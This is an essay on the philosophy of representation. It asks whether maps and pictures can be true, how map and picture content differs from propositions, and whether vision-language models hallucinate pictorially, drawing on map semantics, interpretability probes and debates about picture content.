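# Can maps and pictures be true, and do vision-language models hallucinate differently from text models?

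## Truth-bearers, propositions and models that take in images

A truth-bearer is anything that can be true or false. Philosophers most often give that role to propositions, which are what declarative sentences express. In the standard illustration, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" have said the same thing in different words, and what they have both said is primarily what is true. Maps and photographs are hard to fit into this view. A street map that shows a bridge where the river has none contains an error, and it is natural to call the map false, even though nobody has uttered a sentence.

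*Language Without Propositions* (2026), by Jakub Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University, examines why large language models, which generate text piece by piece, hallucinate, that is, present as fact what the world or their input does not support. In a footnote, Mácha grants that pictures and maps can be truth-bearers, although they are not "propositions proper". David Chalmers had already grouped map-like and pictorial states with beliefs as "generalized propositional attitudes" in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Mácha then applies the distinction between propositions and pictures to hallucination. On this view, language models have propositional hallucinations because they work in text, while the hallucinations of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, are "primarily pictorial".

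The short footnote gives no example of a pictorial hallucination, but a photograph of a table with a red cup and no spoon can illustrate the possibilities. A model given the photograph may write "there is a spoon beside the cup". If asked to redraw the scene, a model may draw a spoon. Some pattern of activity inside a model may also stand for a spoon, whether or not a spoon appears in the output. The first is a sentence and the second is a picture, but it is much less obvious what the third is.

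### Vehicle, format and content

*The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from other things that people ordinarily call "a representation". The vehicle is the physical state that carries the representation, including only the properties that the reader or the system responds to. In a paper map, the vehicle is the printed shapes and colours, but not the type of paper. In a computer, it is the voltage ranges that code for 1s and 0s, and small fluctuations within a range make no difference. In a neural network, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the usual candidate is a vector (a list of numbers recording how active the units in some part of the network are) or a direction in the space of such vectors. The same paper warns that machine-learning researchers often use "representation"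 for any intermediate activity, whether or not it stands for something.

The content of a representation is how it represents things as being, for instance that there is a cup on the table. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani use the word more loosely, for whatever the representation is about, and note that content is traditionally understood in terms of conditions the world has to meet. Questions of truth require the traditional sense, since a cup by itself is neither true nor false.

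The remaining issue, format, is the hardest. A photograph and a verbal description may be of the same person's face, but the photograph is better for finding her in a crowd, and the description for drawing attention to one small feature. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Elisabeth Camp says that format depends on how marks function within a larger system, which includes how people read and manipulate them and how changing one mark affects the overall content. Two physically different systems can therefore share a format.

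Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani borrow an example from Camp's earlier work on baboons. Female baboons keep track of a two-tiered hierarchy, with ranks among families and ranks within each family. If a baboon's brain stored this as a list of sentence-like items ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), one change of status would require many updates. In something like a family tree, moving one individual changes all her rank relations at once. Likewise, moving a cup in a drawing of a table changes its distance from everything else in the drawing, while a written list of distances has to be corrected line by line.

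Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think a model's internal vehicles need not have one of the familiar formats, sentence-like or picture-like. On their account, a vehicle's format depends on which transformations the system can perform on it, and they expect some formats to have no counterpart on paper.

### What a proposition is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* provisionally defines propositions as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common and that are the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This definition specifies the role of propositions but leaves open what kind of thing fills it. The main candidates differ even for a sentence as plain as "That cup is red".

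On one account, which Camp traces to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "That cup is red" picks out all the worlds in which that very cup is red, and it is true if the actual world is among them. On an account that goes back to Bertrand Russell, the proposition is a structure whose parts are the cup itself and the property of being red. Gottlob Frege also held that propositions, which he called thoughts, have parts, but he took the parts to be senses, the ways in which things are presented to a thinker.

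Two plus two is four in every possible world, so "That cup is red and two plus two is four" is true in exactly the same worlds as "That cup is red". On the first account, the two sentences therefore express the same proposition. Many philosophers find this account hard to accept, because it also implies that anyone who believes that one plus one is two thereby believes that there is no greatest natural number. For Russell and Frege, the two sentences express different propositions, because the longer proposition has parts that the shorter one lacks.

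To see how Russell and Frege differ, suppose someone points at the cup in the photograph and says "That cup is red", then points at the same cup through a dim kitchen doorway, without recognising it, and doubts the same words. For a Russellian, there is one cup and one property, and hence one proposition, which the person both believes and doubts. For a Fregean, there are two thoughts, because the cup appears to the person in two ways, and the person is not confused. Frege's own example was the planet Venus, which the Babylonians knew as an evening star and as a morning star without realising they were the same body.

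Whether the question about pictures is substantive depends on which of these accounts we choose. Camp observes that a map or a picture, like a sentence, divides the possibilities into those that fit it and those that don't. If a proposition is just such a division, then every representation that can be true or false has propositional content, and pictures are propositional by definition. One could even write out the photograph as an enormous sentence that gives the colour of each pixel. Camp concludes that the substantive question is about structure, namely whether maps and pictures have parts that combine as the parts of a sentence do, above all through predication, which applies a property to a named thing, as in "that cup is red". That seems right, and it means that pictures can be true without being propositions only on some accounts of propositions.

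Mácha's working definition of a proposition is different again. It requires a discrete, recombinable unit that has a truth-value and some link to a checkable state of affairs, and that an engineer can find and alter independently of the others. This describes a particular format for carrying content more than the content the German and English speakers shared. A model could lack propositions in Mácha's sense and still carry plenty of content that is true or false.

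### Propositional attitudes

Beliefs, hopes, fears and desires are propositional attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* credits Frege and Russell with the classical view that each of these attitudes relates a subject to a proposition. People can hold different attitudes to the same proposition. One guest may believe that there is a spoon on the table, another may hope so, and the host may doubt it.

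The attitudes differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is false if it doesn't. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. So at the table without spoons, the guest who believes there is a spoon is mistaken, but the guest who hopes for one is not. Likewise, if a state inside an image generator stands for a spoon because the user asked for one, it is closer to a goal than to a belief, so it is not false just because the original photograph had no spoons. Chalmers makes a similar point about safety, where it matters a great deal whether a system models a dangerous outcome as having happened or aims at it. Some attitudes also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number, such as a one in four chance of rain.

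A person can have an attitude without attending to it. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are asleep. Chalmers calls such attitudes dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. In a neural network, he would expect to find dispositional attitudes in the weights, which are fixed by training, and occurrent ones in the activations, which change with each input. This is only an expectation, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an attitude. Some hold that believing something is just being disposed to act in certain ways. Jerry Fodor held that it requires an internal representation that means the thing believed and plays the right computational role.

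### From pixels to words, and from words to pixels

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google DeepMind. The model takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. A separate network called a vision encoder computes a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors, one for each square of 56 by 56 pixels. A matrix multiplication then converts these to the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, go into the prompt next to the user's question.

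After that, the process is ordinary text generation. *CWCD* (2026), which is about writing reports on chest X-rays, describes image tokens as "visual words". The language model predicts the next piece of text from the image tokens, the question and the text it has produced so far, then adds that piece and repeats. Nothing in this loop compares the finished sentence with the photograph. The word "spoon" can become likely because of something in the image tokens, or because "a cup and a" comes just before it.

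Vision-language models differ in how they process images. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes models that use a maximum of 70 to 1,120 image tokens, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. It multiplies raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix, adds information about each patch's position, and leaves the rest of the processing to the language model. Every version outputs text. Such a model can write the word "spoon" but cannot draw one, so calling its errors "primarily pictorial" is less straightforward than it first appears. The name "image token" also doesn't settle whether a row of 256 vectors is still a picture in any interesting sense, which is a question about format.

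Image generators, by contrast, output pixels. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes two main methods. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from noise and remove it over many steps until an image is left. Autoregressive generators need a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens and predict an image token by token, much as a language model predicts a sentence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, describe the field's older aim as sampling an image that looks plausible given a prompt. Newer systems also accept reference images, so a user can supply the photograph of the table and ask for the same scene from another angle. If a spoon appears in the result, the generator need not have produced any sentence about spoons.

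Some recent models produce both text and images. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) sorts them by how they make images: with the same token-by-token process they use for text, with diffusion attached to a text model, or with a denoising process over discrete tokens, which in some models is used for both words and images. Such a model could write that there is no spoon on the table and then draw the table with a spoon on it.

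### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a model represents a spoon internally, researchers usually begin by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one specified fact from the model's activity. They might run a thousand photographs through the model, half with a spoon and half without, record the vector *h* at some layer for each, and fit weights *W* and a constant *b* so that *Wh + b* separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, that layer contains information about spoons.

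This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* how it can mislead. The probe may have learned to detect something that often appears with spoons, such as bowls. A powerful enough probe can fit noise. And the later layers of the model may never use the information. Controls exist for the first two problems, such as training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a good example of a control. Its probes read from the image tokens whether an object was the one that the preceding text asked about. Accuracy rose from about chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle and late ones, but it stayed at chance in every layer when the prompt was irrelevant or absent.

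The result depends on the text coming first. In most current models, according to *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the image tokens come before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image tokens contain only information from the image. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) notes that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 puts text first. A probe on its image tokens could therefore be picking up the user's words.

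Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds requires an intervention, because the question is causal. In amnesic probing, researchers delete from *h* the component that lies along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers get worse. Worse answers show that the model was relying on that information, provided the deletion didn't damage anything else. Little follows if the answers don't get worse, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. In activation patching, researchers add information instead. They copy the spoon component from a run on a photograph with a spoon into a run on the photograph without one, and check whether the model now reports a spoon.

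These tests also matter philosophically. Nobody has settled what makes a vector stand for spoons rather than, say, shiny elongated things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the view that, at least in some cases, an internal representation gets its content from its causal role. If that is correct, interventions give evidence about what the vector means as well as whether the model uses it.

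*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how a model tells which of two coloured squares is on the left. Probes showed that the image tokens carried the order of the squares, but patching only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer. The information that affected the answer was spread over whole strips of the image, including blank background. Similarly, if a model reports a spoon that isn't there, the information behind the error need not be in the patch of table where a spoon would go.

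## Whether a map can be true

Mácha claims that maps can be true or false and that they are not propositions proper. These claims are independent. A map has truth conditions if the world has to be a certain way for the map to be true. Whether it has propositional structure depends on how its parts combine. Most philosophers who have written on the meaning of maps accept that maps have truth conditions but disagree about their structure.

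In ordinary talk, people treat maps as true or false. King (2024), in *The Contents of Maps*, found people online calling a Mercator map "a total lie" and warning travellers not to believe the maps of Corsica. King takes such talk as a sign that maps have contents, which people can believe or doubt. This alone is weak evidence, since people also say that mirrors lie. A better reason to think maps have truth conditions is that philosophers have written them down for simple kinds of map.

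### Truth conditions for simple maps

Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi proposed the best-known account in 1999. On their view, a region of a map works like a name and stands for a region of the world, while a colour works like a predicate and stands for a property. Ben Blumson's *Maps and Meaning* explains when a map is true on this account. All the areas of a single colour, such as the blue on a world map, form a layer. A layer is true if and only if the places it covers have the property its colour stands for, in this case being under ocean, and all the other places on the map lack it. The whole map is true if and only if every layer is true.

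Pratt had given a different account in 1993, based on symbols instead of colours. As Camp describes it, each symbol has a type *X*, such as the sign for a post office, and a position (*x*, *y*) on the paper. One rule, *I*, assigns the type to something in the world, and another, *μ*, assigns the position to a place. The symbol is true if and only if *I*(*X*) is at *μ*(*x*, *y*). The whole map is true if and only if all its symbols are true and it leaves out nothing of those types in the area it covers.

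Suppose a map divides a valley into nine square cells and marks three of them as wooded: top left, top middle and centre. Each cell of the real valley is either wooded or bare, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements. On both accounts the map is true of exactly one arrangement, with woods in those three cells and nowhere else, because both include the absence rule, the principle that leaving a place unmarked represents it as lacking what the mark stands for. Casati and Varzi put the rule in clause (b), and Pratt in the requirement that the map leaves nothing out. Without the rule, each of the six blank cells could be wooded or bare, and the map would be true of 2⁶ = 64 arrangements.

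The two accounts differ when the map-maker overlooks a wood. Suppose the bottom right cell is also wooded. For Casati and Varzi, the entire green layer is false, and it has no smaller parts that count as true. For Pratt, all three tree symbols are true, and only the map as a whole is false. Camp finds Pratt's version more natural on this point, because people judge individual marks on a map.

Neither account handles distance properly. The obvious repair, requiring distances on the paper to be proportional to distances in the world, would make good maps false, as Greenberg points out in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*. In Greenberg's example, a map shows landmark B slightly closer to A than to C. A steep slope separates A from B, while B and C are on level ground, so A is actually further from B than C is. The map still contains no error, because a map without contour lines doesn't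 specify height.

Greenberg therefore treats maps as projections. Parallel lines drop from an imaginary plane overhead, through the map, to the ground. The map is accurate from that viewpoint if each marked region lines up with something that has the property its mark stands for. Greenberg prefers "accurate" to "true", but says that maps are accurate relative to a map system just as sentences are true in a language.

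### What a blank means

Michael Rescorla uses the absence rule to argue that marking a map is not predication. "The cup is red" is true if the cup is red, whatever colour the plate is. If colouring a cell green were like calling it wooded, it should likewise leave open whether the other cells are wooded, but under the absence rule it doesn't. Rescorla thinks that dropping the rule to save the comparison with sentences would get the truth conditions wrong. On a map of a mountain range where grey stands for mountains, a gap between two grey patches seems to represent a gap in the range. Without the rule, the map would be true even if there were mountains all through the area shown as a gap.

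In *Mental Maps*, Blumson drops the rule anyway. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says "Portugal is too mountainous", the other will conclude that Spain isn't, although the sentence could be true either way. Philosophers call this a conversational implicature, which a listener infers by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Blumson thinks map readers infer the gap in the range the same way, because a cooperative map-maker would have coloured it grey if there had been mountains there.

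Rescorla had anticipated this, and imagines cutting everything that isn't grey out of the map. Without the absence rule, the cut map has the same truth conditions as the whole one, but only the whole one suggests a gap in the range. Rescorla concludes that implicature can't explain the difference, because two maps with the same truth conditions should have the same implicatures. Blumson denies this, because the whole map has blank paper that the map-maker could have coloured grey and didn't, while the cut map has no paper there. Blumson's reply is more convincing, since what people infer from a remark regularly depends on what else the speaker could easily have said.

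The rule also applies unevenly in practice, which supports Blumson's view. Camp imagines sketching the route from a hotel to a party and marking a petrol station just before an important turn. Nobody would take the sketch to mean that there are no other petrol stations on the way. Greenberg contrasts a printed map for hikers, where no blue almost certainly means no lake, with directions on a napkin. The rule may also hold for one part of a map and not for another. If it holds only for the top row of the valley map, the top right cell has to be bare but each of the other five blank cells may be bare or not, so the map is true of 32 arrangements.

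Without the rule, if a region has the mark, the place it represents has the property. The rule turns this "if" into "if and only if", so a region without the mark represents a place without the property. Greenberg shows that a projection theory can accommodate either version, and takes no stand on whether the stronger one belongs to a map's content or to how people use it.

Someone who wants to include the rule in the truth conditions can still analyze maps in terms of predication. Camp describes a proposal by John Kulvicki that treats a blank as a mark meaning "none of these". The valley map then makes nine predications, three of "wooded" and six of "not wooded", which together are true of exactly one arrangement. Camp objects that this doesn't explain why maps should work this way when sentences don't. The objection is fair, but the proposal still gives the right truth conditions.

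Rescorla also has an argument from erasing marks, which Aguilera, in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, quotes in order to resist it. Delete "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" and nothing true or false remains. Delete a mark from a map and the rest is still true or false. The valley map behaves as follows when someone erases its marks:

| Marks left on the map | Arrangements it is true of, with the absence rule | Arrangements it is true of, without the rule |
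|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 64 |
| Two | 1 | 128 |
| None | 1 | 512 |

Without the absence rule, erasing a mark from a map is like crossing a whole sentence off a list, which leaves the other sentences standing and rules out less than before. With the rule, erasing a mark replaces one arrangement with another, so the old map and the new one can't both be true, and a blank map means that the valley has no woods. Erasing therefore works differently for maps than for lists only if the absence rule is part of a map's truth conditions, so the argument from erasing adds little to the argument from absence.

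The rule also matters for hallucination, because it determines whether an omission is an error. A map that leaves out a real bridge is false if the rule applies and merely incomplete if it doesn't. People who make maps for machines also have to decide whether the rule applies, so that a program that finds no entry for woodland at a location can correctly answer "no" or "unknown". *Making Machine Map Meaning* (Varanka, 2023), written for the US Geological Survey, discusses cartographic absence in connection with knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked statements.

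### Camp's argument about structure

Camp is less convinced than Rescorla by the argument from absence, and bases her own argument on how maps combine their parts. She compares several theories of what holds a proposition together, including predication, and finds that they share four features. The combining operation is digital, meaning it takes one or two separate items at a time. It is general, because it works on nearly anything, even the words of an absurd sentence like "Julius Caesar was a prime number." It is asymmetrical, so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ despite having the same parts. And it is recursive, because it can apply to its own results, as when one sentence contains another.

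Maps have limited generality. A mark can stand for almost any object or property, and it can even be a word, but putting it at a spot on a map always means that what it stands for is at that location. Camp compares this to a family tree, where a shared branching point always means shared ancestry. It is simpler to suppose that the way the tree combines its parts has its own meaning, which limits what the tree can represent. The alternative is that the tree has the full structure of language and people just happen to use it only for descent. Camp draws the same conclusion about maps, which use space to represent space, as about family trees.

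Maps also mostly lack recursion. To show that somebody in a red shirt has a gun, a mapmaker has to put the red-shirt mark and the gun mark together at some location, which claims more than that such a person exists. Some maps appear to have nested content. Camp imagines one where hue shows the most common disease in each area, saturation shows how frequent it is, and texture shows how reliable the frequency figure is. Reliability applies to the claim about frequency, which applies to the disease. But Camp says this order comes from what the marks mean. No rearrangement of them would make the frequency figure qualify the texture, whereas "Bob", "loves" and "Mary" can be arranged to say either that Bob loves Mary or that Mary loves Bob.

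Camp also denies that a map is a conjunction (a string of claims joined by "and"), which is how Casati and Varzi, and also Pratt, treat it. Separate claims can be changed one at a time. If a region's woods and lakes are on two sheets, a printer can correct the woods and forget the lakes. On a single sheet, the distances all change together, as they did in the drawing of the cup.

Camp's argument is strong but narrower than her paper's title suggests. Her model of propositional structure is an idealised logic, and she acknowledges that real languages are messier. The argument doesn't count against maps having truth conditions. Camp says that people plausibly assess maps as true or false, usually with some purpose in mind and often for only part of what the map represents.

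### Maps with no fixed place, and maps used as orders

Camp gives a counterexample to the idea that positions on a map are names. If they were, a map of no particular place would be incomplete, like a sentence without its subject. She imagines drawing the estate she would build if she won the lottery, with a pond, two gardens, a circular driveway and a house with a corner tower, but without choosing a site or a scale. The drawing is complete enough to rule out many ways the estate could turn out, and if she won, she could give it to an architect as an instruction to build it that way.

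In another of Camp's examples, the head of a drugstore chain draws one floor plan and sends it to every branch as an order. Once the staff have rearranged the shelves, the chain gives customers copies of the same plan so they can find the toothbrushes.

Camp suggests that positions on such maps are less like names than like the phrase "there is a place where". The estate map would then be true if things were arranged somewhere as it shows. This works for a map used as an order, since any site will do, but it makes a map used as an assertion far too easy to make true. A valley map that belonged to no valley would be true if some nine squares of land on Earth had woods in the right three, and some surely do. The map can be false only because somebody uses it to describe a particular valley.

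Greenberg separates a map's cartographic content, which is how it represents things as arranged in space, from its discourse effect, which is what someone uses that content to do on a given occasion. People use road maps to describe how things are and planners' maps to prescribe how things should be. Each use normally has a target, the place and time that the map is supposed to fit, such as Vermont in 1800. The target is not part of the content. The content determines which situations the map would represent accurately, and we judge the map by whether its target is one of them.

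The blueprint therefore gives no reason to deny that maps have truth conditions. While the architect is working from the estate map, it is unfulfilled, like a desire, and calling it false would be a mistake. Once the house is built, a visitor can use the same drawing as a guide, and it may then be wrong about where the pond is. Likewise, the sentence "It is raining" is neither true nor false until someone says it at some time and place. The blueprint is evidence against treating positions as names, but it doesn't rule out predication. As Camp allows, a defender of predication in maps can still say that marks work as predicates and positions as quantifiers, the logician's term for words like "some" and "every".

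### Predication without sentences

Blumson defends predication and further argues that maps have the same kind of structure as language. The main example is contour lines. Suppose the smallest ring on a hill stands for 500 metres, and each larger ring stands for 20 metres less than the ring just inside it. The seventh ring is then at 380 metres, and the same two rules cover a hill with any number of rings. Blumson compares this to "the father of the father of Annette", which anyone who has learned one rule can extend indefinitely.

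The contour rule is recursive, but it doesn't put one claim inside another, which Camp's opponents also need. Each application yields another height at another place, which is still a case of "X is here". Contour lines are a good example for Blumson's own purpose, which was to explain how people can understand indefinitely many new maps.

Blumson doesn't accept all of Casati and Varzi's theory either. *Maps and Meaning* argues that regions can't work like names, because there are too many of them. Nine names would be enough for the valley map. But if a wood can have any outline, moving its edge by a millimetre produces a new region, and nobody could learn one by one what infinitely many regions stand for. Casati and Varzi require map regions to touch or contain one another just as the regions in the world do. Blumson replies that this settles what some regions stand for only once the reader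 knows what others stand for.

Greenberg holds an intermediate position. A sentence has separate words for picking out a thing and giving it a property, but a single mark on a map does both. The mark's type gives the property, by a convention that the legend may list, and its position picks out the thing, by geometry. Greenberg concludes that maps still have a division between subject and predicate at a deeper level, even though they have no separate parts for each.

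Aguilera thinks that Camp and Rescorla define predication too strictly. Their notion of a predicate comes from formal logic, where "is red" has an empty slot that a name or a quantifier can fill. Aguilera borrows a less demanding notion from Wilfrid Sellars, on which predicating is just characterising a particular thing. If writing "A" above "B" on a page represents that thing A is above thing B, then the arrangement predicates the relation without a third symbol. For marks with conventional meanings, Aguilera adds a notion from Tyler Burge. On the London Tube map, "Victoria" works as a name, and the circle beside it attributes the property of being an interchange.

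Aguilera argues that this is predication because maps can serve as premises alongside sentences. In the example, Sally wants to travel from Victoria to Brixton and has heard that a single journey between zones 1 and 2 costs £5.90 in cash. The map shows Victoria in zone 1 and Brixton in zone 2, so she concludes that her journey will cost £5.90. The sentence alone doesn't support this conclusion, because only the map shows which zone each station is in. Aguilera explains the inference by an overlap in structure, since the sentence and the map both attribute being in a zone to stations, the sentence with a predicate and the map by position.

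One could reply that Sally first turns the relevant part of the map into a sentence. Aguilera answers that this step would be redundant and take more effort. That may be so, but it is a conjecture about Sally's mind, and Aguilera describes the proposal as mainly exploratory. Sally's inference shows that maps and sentences share content, but not which format she reasons in.

Much of the disagreement between Aguilera and Camp is about how to use the word "predicate". Aguilera agrees that maps have no quantifiers and that only language has predicates with slots, and criticises Camp for comparing map positions to quantifiers. Camp agrees that maps place properties at locations. They differ on whether what maps and sentences share is enough to explain reasoning that mixes the two. That is the interesting issue for anyone who thinks animals or machines have internal maps.

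### A transit diagram, a misplaced town and an outdated map

Greenberg sets aside transit diagrams like the Tube map, which distort distances, but they still have truth conditions. The Tube map would be false if it put Brixton in zone 1 or joined two stations that no train connects. Drawing two distant stations close together isn't an error, because the diagram doesn't use distance to represent anything. The absence rule applies only to some marks. If no line joins two stations, passengers may infer that there is no direct train, but the white space between the lines doesn't mean that London has no parks.

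The diagram's structure doesn't quite fit the formula "X is here", because it mainly shows that X connects to Y. Camp can accommodate this, since she allows "here" to be a position relative to other things. Her underlying point also holds, because joining two stations with a line always means that they are connected, and no way of joining them would mean that one is older than the other.

If a map of 200 towns has one town in the wrong place, the map as a whole is false on Casati and Varzi's account and on Pratt's, though for Pratt the other 199 symbols are still true. Most people would still call it a good map, and a driver far from the error could rely on it. Tim Crane would say that this partial success is a matter of accuracy, because truth doesn't come in degrees. Camp replies that people judge long books in the same way, even though books consist of sentences.

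The number of errors that one misplaced town causes depends on how the map represents location. If the map is a list of separate claims about location, one claim in 200 is wrong. If it directly represents how far each town is from every other, as Camp thinks, then it represents 19,900 distances, and up to 199 of them are wrong. The absence rule also affects the count, because the map now shows a town where there is none and leaves out a town where there is one. The map is false however the errors are counted, but the count matters to anyone scoring a map for errors, including a map drawn by a model.

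An outdated map is easier to explain. Suppose a surveyor correctly mapped the valley in 1990, and loggers cleared the centre cell in 2005. The map is still true of the valley in 1990, but it is false for someone who uses it tomorrow to look for shade. The marks and the content are the same, and only the target has changed. Greenberg accounts for this by giving each viewpoint a time as well as a position. The sentence "The valley has three woods" went out of date in the same year for the same reason, so the outdated map is no evidence either way about whether maps have propositional structure.

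## Whether a picture can be true or only accurate

People readily call a map false, but they usually call a photograph or a drawing accurate or inaccurate. In *Pictures, propositions, and predicates*, Gregory (2020) considers whether this is only a habit of speech, since calling a photograph "true" of a certain place at a certain time would hardly be wrong. Others think the choice of word matters because they believe pictures cannot be true.

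The art historian Ernst Gombrich, in *Art and Illusion* (1960), wrote that calling a picture true or false makes no more sense than calling a statement blue or green. One of his examples is *The Lackawanna Valley*, which George Inness painted in 1855 as an advertisement for a railway. Only one track ran into the engine shed, but the railway's president insisted that Inness paint four or five, since the company would have them eventually. Inness gave in and hid that patch behind puffs of smoke. Gombrich thought the lie was in the advertisement, not the painting. If the president had shown shareholders the same canvas as a picture of planned improvements, it would have illustrated a true statement. The *Nuremberg Chronicle* of 1493 reuses one woodcut of a medieval city with captions naming it as Damascus, Ferrara, Milan and Mantua, and Gombrich thinks that only the captions are false.

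John Hyman, in *Truth and Truthfulness in Painting*, objects that Gombrich's only argument is an appeal to the authority of logicians, and that Gombrich elsewhere praised the painter John Constable for wanting "nothing but the truth". Hyman defines truth as agreement with reality, so a representation in words or paint is true if and only if things are as it represents them.

Gombrich's examples are a better argument than the appeal to authority, because they show that the same marks can accompany both true and false claims. But the sentence "There are four tracks here" is also true in one railway yard and false in another, and nobody concludes from this that sentences can't be true. So the examples show that we can't assess a picture until we know what someone is using it to represent.

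### Accuracy in degrees

In *Is perception a propositional attitude?* (2009), Tim Crane argues that the correctness of a picture is not truth, because correctness comes in degrees and truth does not. One portrait, for example, can be more accurate than another. Crane's main interest is perceptual experience, which he thinks represents the world and can be accurate or inaccurate without having propositional content.

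Hyman rejects the first premise and says that Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington is more truthful than Sir Thomas Lawrence's. But Hyman assumes that truth comes in degrees without arguing for it. Crane seems to be right about single claims, since "There is a spoon on the table" can't be 97 per cent true.

A picture may be more like a long series of claims than a single claim. Suppose a drawing of a kitchen has 100 details, 97 of them right, and someone else describes the kitchen in 100 sentences, 97 of them true. Both the drawing and the description are partly right, and both would be better with 99. If we join the sentences with "and", the resulting long sentence is false whether 97 or 99 of its parts are true, but it is more accurate with 99. Degrees of accuracy alone therefore don't distinguish pictures from sentences.

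Grzankowski (2015), in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, considers two ways to develop this comparison. One is to treat a picture's content as a long conjunction, and its accuracy as roughly the share of the parts that are true. The other is to treat the content as a set of separate propositions. Grzankowski illustrates the second with a sentence from Josh Dever: "Barack Obama, formerly governor of Illinois, is the 44th president of The United States". Obama was the 44th president but was never governor, and Dever concludes that the sentence expresses two propositions and has no single truth-value. This might explain why people don't call a picture simply false when it has one mistake.

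Crane could reply that the figure of 97 is arbitrary for the drawing because the drawing, unlike the list of sentences, isn't already divided into parts we can count. Like the misplaced town on the map, a cup drawn too far to the left is one error if we count positions and several if we count distances. A count of right and wrong details also can't show that drawing the cup slightly too tall is a smaller mistake than drawing it much too tall.

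These are real differences, but sentences can also be nearly right. If a cup is 10.4 centimetres tall, "It is 10 centimetres tall" is closer to the truth than "It is 14 centimetres tall", though both are false. Crane's argument requires that pictures have only a graded standard and no all-or-nothing one. Greenberg agrees with Crane that accuracy comes in degrees and truth doesn't, but states the accuracy conditions of pictures in terms of perfect accuracy, which a picture has when it misrepresents nothing. Perfect accuracy is all-or-nothing, and it is hard to distinguish from truth as Hyman defines it. Most pictures misrepresent something, but most long books also contain false statements.

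### A picture of no spoon

Crane has another argument, which Mark Sainsbury made independently in 2005. Every proposition has a negation, which is true exactly when the proposition is false. But, as Sainsbury wrote, "There is no such thing as the negation of a picture". Crane also says that a picture can't be used to deny what it shows, or to offer it as one of two alternatives, unless someone adds a non-pictorial symbol.

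A photograph of a table with only a cup on it shows bare wood beside the cup. Grzankowski agrees with Crane and Sainsbury that this doesn't depict the absence of a spoon. If it did, it would also depict the absence of unicorns, and a picture of something red would depict it as not green, not blue and so on without end. Still, the photograph rules out a spoon on the visible part of the table, because a table with a spoon there would look different. The sentence "The cup is red all over" likewise rules out a green cup without containing the word "not". If a jug blocked part of the table, the photograph would leave open whether there was a spoon behind it. Similarly, in Dominic Lopes's example, a picture of a man in a large hat leaves open whether he is bald.

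A picture can't by itself rule out a spoon and leave everything else open. A sign with a red bar across a spoon can, but the bar is a symbol, since nobody thinks the sign shows a bar lying on top of a spoon.

A mosaic of nine tiles, each black or white, can depict another mosaic of the same kind. As with the nine-cell map of the valley, there are 512 possible patterns. A complete picture fits exactly one of them, so its negation would have to fit the other 511. If the artist can also paint a tile grey to leave its colour open, a picture with *k* grey tiles fits 2*ᵏ* patterns. Since 511 is not a power of two, no picture in this system is the negation of a complete picture.

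Pictures can express disjunction (joining claims with "or") only in special cases. If two complete pictures differ in one tile, a third picture with that tile in grey fits those two patterns and no others. But if the first picture has black in the top left and white in the top right, and the second differs only in having these swapped, no picture fits just those two patterns. Painting both corners grey gives a picture that fits four patterns, including two that neither original fits.

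Grzankowski accepts that pictures have such limits but denies that these limits show what kind of content pictures have. Some researchers have reported that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no words for certain numbers. If so, its speakers can't say that there are fifteen coins on the table, but what they do say is still true or false. There could even be a language with exactly the limits of the mosaic, in which every sentence is a string of clauses like "tile one is black and tile two is white". Its speakers couldn't say "not" or "or", but their sentences would still express propositions, so the argument from negation fails.

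Grzankowski also reverses the argument. Someone can hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was". The speaker has negated something, and only propositions have negations, so the painting must supply a proposition. Crane could answer that "this" refers to the painting's content, which need not be propositional, and that the proposition comes from adding "is how it was". Grzankowski replies with a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. If someone tells a sceptical viewer "That's possible", "that" seems to stand for a proposition, because on the usual theory "possible" applies to propositions.

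This last step isn't convincing. A yoga teacher can demonstrate a difficult pose and say "That's possible", where "that" stands for the pose and the teacher means that somebody could get into it. Similarly, "That's possible" said of the picture could mean that there could be a place from which things look like that. The picture would then supply less than a complete proposition.

### Pictures as predicates

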